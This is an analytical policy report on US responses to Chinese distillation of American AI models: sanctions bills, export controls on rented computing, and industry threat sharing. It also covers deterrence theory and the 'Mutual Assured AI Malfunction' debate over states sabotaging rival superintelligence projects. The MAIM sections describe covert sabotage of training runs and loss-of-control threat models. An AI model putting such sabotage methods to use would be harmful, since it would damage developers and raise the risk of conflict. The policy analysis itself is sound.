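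The main bill in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it would create a public list of "AI Model Extraction Attackers" and make them eligible for the Entity List and blocking sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 a week after its introduction, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. Huxiu reported in July that the House had passed the bill, probably confusing the House with its committee. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January.

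A version drafted in June for a larger bill (House Rules Committee, 2026) calls model training that follows the owner's terms a legitimate research method, distinct from an extraction attack. This protects ordinary research but gives private companies a lot of influence over who could face sanctions, because a developer could forbid a use it once permitted by rewriting its terms. A milder bipartisan bill from October would have NIST, the US standards agency, write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

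Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in a post on X on 22 July. He said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that crosses the line into intellectual property theft (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*), but he did not say where that line was.

The Commerce Department was also reluctant to use the list. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek in 2025, but the department held back that and more than 100 other listings to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to AsiaOne's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*. Its first additions since October 2025 were the seven companies in Southeast Asia, listed in November over the risk of chip diversion. They include a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, which called the listing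 a mistake, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. Z.AI, one of the companies accused of distillation, has been on the list since January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, not for distillation.

#### The rule on rented computing

The strongest new restriction, in force since 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies with headquarters in China. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of chip power. An Nvidia H100 rates about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them, which is enough for small customers but not for a company training a flagship model. In guidance of 1 December, the department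 gave some operators that already provide such services until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

The same rule formally removed the Biden administration's export control on the weights of advanced closed models, which the next administration had already said it would not enforce. A thief would not have applied for a licence, so with the control in force, prosecutors could have charged him with an unlicensed export without proving that the weights were a trade secret or that a foreign government benefited.

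Congress may go further. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that House leaders of both parties want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, which was unfinished on 1 December. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them.

### How far laboratories can share information

By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect distillation, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The companies have published little about how this works. The Frontier Model Forum would be a natural channel. The three founded this industry body with Microsoft in 2023, and its members agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Huizenga's draft bill and a report by the House China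 committee encouraged a similar centre for sharing information, with government help.

Antitrust law limits what competitors may tell one another. Sharing the internet address of a reseller's server is probably safe, and in 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement among the three companies to refuse the same customer would be riskier, because a court might see it as a boycott. Exchanging prices or product plans would also be riskier. The companies can reduce the risk if they share only technical indicators and each decides for itself whom to ban.

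The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies an antitrust exemption and some protection from lawsuits when they share threat indicators. It covers distillation imperfectly, because its definition of a threat excludes conduct that "solely involves" breaking consumer terms of service. Using fake identities and repeatedly evading bans probably amounts to more than breaking those terms. Congress let the act lapse in autumn 2025 and then revived it only for short periods, so a developer should check that it is in force before relying on it.

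Privacy law also limits what developers can share. Account records and internet addresses can be personal data under EU law, and prompts may contain a customer's trade secrets or medical history. The 2015 act requires companies to remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. A developer can usually do this by sharing an encoded fingerprint of a payment card and the timing of requests, but not the prompts.

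### What the measures achieve

An indictment of someone in China seldom leads to a trial, because the US has no extradition treaty with China, but it can still stop the accused from travelling. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer seeking aircraft-engine secrets, went to Belgium in 2018 to meet an engineer. Belgian police arrested him, and a US court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The US sent him home in a prisoner exchange in 2024. The risk of such an arrest might deter an engineer at Moonshot who wants to attend foreign conferences more than a hacker who never leaves China.

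Z.AI has continued to develop models since it was added to the Entity List. Nearly two years after its listing, the company released GLM-5.4, and it has been training a larger model with about 3 trillion weights. Listed organizations can sometimes still obtain chips. A listed Chinese university with close military ties bought Nvidia H200 chips in October, according to a Reuters report cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. Listed companies can also set up new subsidiaries. A US rule would automatically extend the restrictions to any subsidiary they own by half or more, but the US government suspended it for a year in late 2025 as part of a trade truce.

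Critics say the latest listings are also weak. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the US National Security Council, objected that the department had not applied its rule on foreign-made products to Megaspeed, the best known of the seven companies. He said this left Megaspeed free to buy chips made abroad, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed und sechs weitere Firmen auf der Entity List* (2026). The rule on rented computing narrows this gap by also requiring licences for most advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

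Technical defences and limits on rented computing seem to hurt Chinese developers more than listings do. Z.AI missed its planned November release of the larger model, GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had improved, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. These claims come from unnamed people, and companies could easily blame foreign restrictions for delays that have other causes. But the claims fit what Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA. He said that blocking distillation mainly affects the later stages of training and soon slows updates, while limits on remote computing affect the basic training of flagship models.

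US policy has also been inconsistent. By May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba, which US agencies accused of industrial-scale distillation four months later. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted its H200 shipments to China.

#### Models that anyone can download

Sanctions are a poor way to take a published model out of use. The Entity List restricts what Americans send to a company, so a US start-up could still download Kimi K3 if Moonshot were listed. Blocking sanctions would stop the start-up from paying Moonshot for online access or support, but would not remove the copy already on the start-up's servers. It is unclear whether the president could forbid the download. The emergency-powers law behind most sanctions exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 two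 federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok partly for that reason. No court appears to have decided whether the exemption covers model weights.

Some of the harm would fall on Americans who use Chinese models. Just Security, which favours sanctions, predicts that an Entity List designation would cause little immediate disruption, but says stronger measures would affect businesses and governments that have built Chinese AI into their work. A company that runs downloaded weights could keep using them without updates, while one that depends on a Chinese developer's online service would have to switch suppliers at short notice. Just Security therefore recommends starting with the Entity List, then sanctioning individuals and resellers, and blocking the developers themselves only if the copying continues.

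### China's response and its own protections

China has threatened retaliation without saying what form it would take. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that on 9 September China's commerce ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the US suppressed Chinese AI companies on the pretext of distillation. The ministry presumably used "countermeasures" loosely, to mean any retaliation. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets the government freeze assets and refuse visas in response to foreign sanctions. US AI developers sell little in China, so Just Security expects export controls on critical minerals to do more damage than such measures. Washington held back DeepSeek's listing, which suggests that it takes the possibility of retaliation seriously.

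Chinese officials were more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, according to a US official cited by Reuters, but they made no firm commitments. A policy package that eight Chinese agencies published in January supports distillation for industrial uses, though Chinese government documents contain no instructions for companies to copy American models. Some Chinese developers have asked the industry ministry what separates ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

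China also protects its own developers. Since 2021 its criminal law has punished anyone who steals or supplies trade secrets for a foreign organisation or individual, with five years or more in prison for serious cases. Prosecutors don't have to show any benefit to a foreign government, so if an engineer took a Chinese company's files to an American start-up, the reverse of Ding's case, it would be easier to prove as commercial espionage. Chinese courts can also protect models under competition law. In 2025 a Beijing court ruled for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, against a company that had copied the structure and weights of the model behind one of Douyin's filters.

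China's controls extend to people. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the US, partly for fear that these travelers would reveal secrets or be arrested. According to other reports that spring, some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports. By July 2026 Beijing was considering tighter export controls on AI and semiconductors, according to Lenta.ru's *Американский министр допустил введение санкций против китайских ИИ-компаний* (2026). If the new controls covered model weights, Chinese developers might have to stop publishing their best models, and American companies could lose access to them without any action by Washington.

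## Deterring the next attack

Deterrence means persuading a possible attacker that an attack isn't worth it. Sanctions and prosecutions deter only if the next attacker expects the same treatment, and the US government does not appear to have punished any company for distillation yet. Defenders can also make attacks less likely to succeed, and governments can agree on limits or threaten something much worse than sanctions.

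### Denial, punishment and norms

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two kinds of deterrence in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Denial lowers the attacker's chance of getting what it wants, as when a developer keeps its weights in an isolated enclave. Punishment increases the harm the attacker expects to suffer in return, as when a government freezes a thief's assets.

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat has to include a promise, because the target must believe it will escape punishment if it holds back. US policy makes that hard for Chinese AI companies to believe. The November rule on rented computing covers every company headquartered in China, so a developer that has never copied a US model faces the same limits as one that has.

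Joseph Nye, a scholar of international relations, added two mechanisms in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017). One is entanglement, where an attack would also hurt the attacker. For example, a Chinese developer that trains on Claude's answers would suffer if sabotage took Claude offline. The other is norms, which deter because a state that breaks them damages its reputation.

The evidence that norms deter theft is mixed. In 2016 the US security company FireEye reported that break-ins by China-based groups had fallen sharply since mid-2014. The fall seemed to show that the promise Obama and Xi made in September 2015 had worked, but it began over a year before the promise. The indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014, or Xi's reorganisation of the army, may explain it better.

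### When an attack pays

Suppose a state would gain 100 units from stealing a model and has a 60 percent chance of success. It also faces a 20 percent chance of a penalty worth 200. Its expected gain is 60 and its expected penalty is 40, so it attacks. In general, an attack pays if

$$p \times G > q \times L$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $G$ the gain, $q$ the chance of a penalty and $L$ the loss it would cause.

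If better defences cut the chance of success to 30 percent, the expected gain falls to 30 and the attack is no longer worthwhile, even though investigators are no better at identifying the attacker. To deter the attack through punishment alone, the victim's government would have to raise the chance of a penalty above 30 percent or its size above 300.

This assumes that the attacker knows the odds and cares only about the average result. It also assumes that the attack itself requires no resources, that a failed attempt gains nothing, and that the risk of a penalty is the same whether the attack succeeds or fails. The least realistic assumption is probably that the attacker tries only once.

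| Case | Expected gain | Expected penalty | Does the attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 40 | Yes |
| Chance of success cut to 30% | 30 | 40 | No |
| Chance of a penalty raised to 35% instead | 60 | 70 | No |
| Two tries at 30% each, with one 20% chance of a penalty for both | 51 | 40 | Yes |
| Chance of success 30%, but a gain of 1,000 | 300 | 40 | Yes |

A second attempt can make the attack worthwhile again, unless it carries its own risk of a penalty. Developers therefore need to detect failed attempts, and governments need to respond to them.

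In the last case, a state thinks a stolen model could decide a war. To deter it, the defender would have to cut the state's chance of success below 4 percent or threaten a penalty above 1,500, far more than sanctions on a few companies could impose.

The attacker also acts on its own estimates, which may be wrong. If it believes its chance of success is 45 percent when the true figure is 30, it will attack anyway. A developer that publishes the results of outside security tests may therefore deter more attacks than one that keeps its defences secret, provided it doesn't reveal how to get past them.

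### The case for constant contest

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett reject deterrence as the main strategy for cyberspace, though they still think it can prevent cyber operations that would amount to an armed attack. In *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), they argue that networks keep states in constant contact and new weaknesses always appear, so a rival can make large gains through many small operations, none of which justifies a war. A state that only threatens to respond to attacks will keep losing to such operations. They want it to act continuously instead, by finding rivals' tools, disrupting their operations and fixing weaknesses before rivals can use them. They call this persistent engagement, and developed it with Emily Goldman in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022).

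US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, adopted the idea in 2018. The Washington Post reported that, around that year's midterm elections, the command cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake accounts.

Cyber Command could watch the servers of a group that targets AI developers, then warn the developers or disable the servers before a theft. This would work best against hackers. It would not have stopped Linwei Ding, who copied files he could already open, and it would do little against people who copy a model by sending it ordinary requests through resellers.

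Fischerkeller and Harknett expect rivals to learn unspoken limits through repeated contact. Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, warned in 2019 that repeated contact could have the opposite effect, because each side may see its own operations as defence and the other's as aggression. China's complaint about its time centre fits his warning, since an American officer might call the alleged access a precaution.

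The two strategies overlap more than their supporters suggest. Disrupting a hacking group lowers its chance of success, which is also how denial works. Disruption also deals with repeated attempts better than a single threat does.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the claim that states will deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares it with mutual assured destruction, under which no nuclear power attacks another because the victim could destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer, so he helps to run the kind of project that rival states would threaten to sabotage under MAIM.

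Their argument has four steps:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state. It might even cancel out their nuclear weapons, for example by locating their submarines.
2. A state that lost control of such a system would endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop a reckless project whether they expect it to succeed or fail.
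3. Sabotage is easier than protection. Nothing can currently defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and hackers and insiders could still reach it.
4. A state that understands this will expect its rivals to disable its project before completion, so it will hold back.

They think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. The states only have to recognise it.

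#### From spying to strikes

| Rung of the ladder | Examples in *Superintelligence Strategy* | Is it an armed attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings | No |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often | Almost never |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, deleting code | Only if the harm is grave enough |
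| Physical strikes | Attacks on data centres or their power plants | Yes |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to assets unrelated to AI | Yes for the attacks, though a threat alone is not one |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. They want states to develop more cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles, and they note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide sabotage.

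That secrecy is a problem for a theory of deterrence. If engineers mistake sabotage for a bug, as the victims of fast16 may have done, the attack delays their project but their government receives no warning to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by requiring that each side know the other is ready to sabotage its projects. A government can advertise its readiness without revealing which faults it caused, but its rival may then suspect sabotage whenever a training run goes badly.

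#### What would keep it stable

Several conditions would help keep the standoff from turning into a war. Rivals should make clear what each step of escalation involves and which AI projects they would consider threatening. They should keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, which might not respond to threats. Large data centres should be far from cities, so that a strike kills fewer people. Inspections should distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services for customers, possibly using AI inspectors that report only whether a site follows the rules.

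Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) requires AI projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage, which is the hardest condition for a developer to accept. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 1972 treaty in which Washington and Moscow limited missile defences, and suggest that states agree not to fortify their data centres. They also want developers to protect model weights from terrorists. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, say that a project's security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage it. That suggests roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, because SL4 would already stop much of what a rival's intelligence service would try. A developer that reached SL5 would be safer from theft but would weaken MAIM.

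### Objections to MAIM and the replies

Wildeford and Delaney, who work on AI policy at a US think tank, argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks most of what makes nuclear deterrence stable. They point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously goes too far.

A comment written in the voice of the paper's authors, posted under their article, proposes a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. The commenter expects this stage to take months and thinks rivals could notice and disrupt it. This red line is more precise than a general ban on dangerous AI, but a foreign intelligence service might still be unable to tell when a developer had gone from automating 80 percent of its research to 95 percent.

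The red line also requires a rival to stop something it may already be doing. Schelling called this compellence and thought it was harder than deterrence because the target has to back down visibly.

#### Will rivals see it in time?

A state could hide a project underground or spread the training over many small sites. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make timing the central issue in a similar scenario, "Threat of Sabotage". Rivals must be able to detect and stop a project within its breakout time, the time a state needs to move secretly beyond the permitted level of AI.

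For example, if a rival needs three months to notice a secret project and two more to sabotage it, its threat of sabotage works only if breakout takes more than five months. If better algorithms cut breakout time to four months, the rival would be too late. States could lengthen breakout time by dismantling data centres, as they once scrapped warships and missiles under arms treaties, or allow inspections so that rivals detect projects sooner.

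MIRI favours an international halt to frontier AI development, so it has a reason to stress the weaknesses of the alternatives. But Barnett and Scher say they are uncertain how stable the arrangement would be. They rate the risk of war under it as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium.

#### Who did it, and what happens next?

Wildeford and Delaney write that AI could imitate another state's methods, or that a swarm of AI agents might attack with no clear operator. Difficulty in identifying an attacker matters less when threatening a racing state, since everyone knows who owns the data centre, than when responding to an attack. If a US training run failed, Washington might retaliate against China for sabotage by Russia, or for a fault in the run's own software. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats the lack of obvious traces mainly as an advantage, because it limits the diplomatic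 damage.

The threat of sabotage may also be hard to believe, because the sabotaged state could retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear policy, under which the US might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. Clear escalation ladders and remote data centres would reduce the danger, but the US would still have to accept an attack on its most valuable projects without escalating.

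#### What if sabotage stops working?

Sabotage may get harder as developers improve their security. Victims can also learn from each attack how to block the next one, so Barnett and Scher ask whether states could eventually run out of methods. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that this would be dangerous, because if well-defended projects could resist hackers and insiders, only the threat of missiles would remain. A government might then fire on a building because it wrongly believed a rival was training a decisive system there.

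MAIM's defenders reply that states should deliberately remain vulnerable. A second commenter under Wildeford and Delaney's article says that states might agree to keep their computing centralised, accept transparency measures and avoid hardening their infrastructure. This could work if both governments preferred a standoff to a race, but a government that expected to win the race would have little reason to agree.

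Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that deterrence can only be temporary, because better chips and methods will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. For deterrence to work, leaders on both sides would already have to believe in MAIM, and there is always a risk that somebody "doesn't get the word". They still don't reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war and they can't say which is riskier. They think a few years of delay might be valuable if researchers used them to make AI safer.

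The second commenter accepts that nuclear deterrence is much more stable than MAIM and that the paper could have been clearer about whether it predicts MAIM or recommends it. As a prediction, MAIM has little support so far. No government appears to have publicly threatened to sabotage a rival's AI project, and developers keep building larger ones.

### How much delay would strikes buy?

A public simulation estimates how long destroying computing would delay the US or China in reaching certain levels of AI, up to superintelligence. It starts with the amount of computing each level requires, then projects how fast each country's computing will grow and how much that computing will improve AI methods. It then removes some of the computing and compares the new date for reaching each level with the original one. The cases differ in how much the attacker destroys, whether it also hits chip production,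 whether it keeps attacking, and whether the victim gives its remaining chips to one developer.

All the cases are physical strikes, so every one exceeds the threshold of armed attack.

| Case | What the attacker destroys | Result | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres only | 50 to 90 percent of a country's AI computing, once | Very little delay | Yes |
| Chip production only | The main factories that make and package advanced chips | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, which shrinks as powerful AI gets closer | Yes |
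| Both | Data centres and chip factories together | A similar peak, but strikes stay effective for longer | Yes |
| Continuing strikes | Both, then 90 percent of new computing every month | The longest delay | Yes |
| Hacking, insiders and theft | Not simulated | Unknown | Usually no |

Strikes on data centres achieve little because each year's construction exceeds the previous year's. Suppose a country's computing doubles every year and an attacker destroys 90 of its 100 units. If construction continues on schedule, it adds 100 units in the first year and has 110 instead of 200, which puts it about ten months behind. After the second year it has 310 units instead of 400 and is only four or five months behind.

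The victim can also adapt by giving 90 percent of its remaining computing to its leading developer, which nearly cancels the effect of the combined strikes. After weaker attacks on chip production, that developer could have more computing than it would have had without them. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, might therefore speed up the leading American project by frightening the US government into concentrating its resources.

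Strikes in the last year before superintelligence produced at most three years of delay in every case. The attacker would have to hit several dozen sites in a nuclear-armed country, and probably factories in Taiwan as well. China would find this especially hard because it has more targets to destroy, is less able to reach them, and would damage its own supply of chips.

These results depend on forecasts of AI progress that nobody can check yet, including the assumption that AI will greatly speed up AI research. The simulation also assumes that the victim keeps building at full speed. If investors refused to pay for data centres that might be bombed, and the government didn't pay instead, the delay would be longer.

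The simulation weakens the case for missiles as a last resort, but it can't settle whether MAIM would work, because Hendrycks and colleagues rely mainly on hacking and insiders. There seems to be no comparable public estimate of the delay those methods would cause. Both a state threatening such sabotage and its rival would have to guess how long the delay would be.

### Restraint by agreement

Washington and Beijing have begun to discuss AI accidents, which is easier than agreeing to limit attacks. Trump and Xi decided in May 2026 to start government talks, the first since a single meeting in Geneva two years earlier, according to Xiao Qian's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, supports practical cooperation alongside competition. The Geneva meeting had gone poorly. The US sent technical experts, while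 China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, the US planned to raise the issue of AI-directed cyberattacks with China, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. The two governments then announced regular talks and a channel for reporting incidents, in statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called these "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while China's State Council called them "AI incidents". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

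#### What has followed

The channel was apparently still unfinished in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that the talks with China had begun and that the two countries were setting up a direct line for prompt warnings, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

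Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's official news agency was less specific, saying Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

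#### What a channel can prevent

The incident channel could help after an accident like the Hugging Face breach. If OpenAI's test agents had broken into Alibaba instead, Beijing might well have blamed the NSA. A quick call from Washington could have stopped China from retaliating for something no government had ordered. Tsinghua CISS, Xiao's research centre, has similarly warned that rivals could mistake cyber incidents involving AI for deliberate escalation.

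A state that sabotaged a training run on purpose could use a hotline between governments to claim it was an accident. The other side may also refuse to answer. After the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

The channel will also need officials who can act on a warning. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies that can evaluate models and authorise a response, the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process". The two governments could start by defining an incident, naming the offices that must answer and setting a deadline for warnings. Samm Sacks of New America, a US think tank, told ThePrint that a way to share observations and monitor incidents together would be an important starting point, though she expected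 limited results.

None of this yet limits theft, distillation or sabotage. It also does little to meet MAIM's conditions, because the two countries have not announced agreed red lines, inspections of data centres or a promise not to fortify them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that rivals can cooperate, as they did in the Cold War, but that agreements on advanced AI would need verification and penalties for cheating. Such agreements look distant. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, and the US had tightened its limits on chips for China three days before he met Xi.
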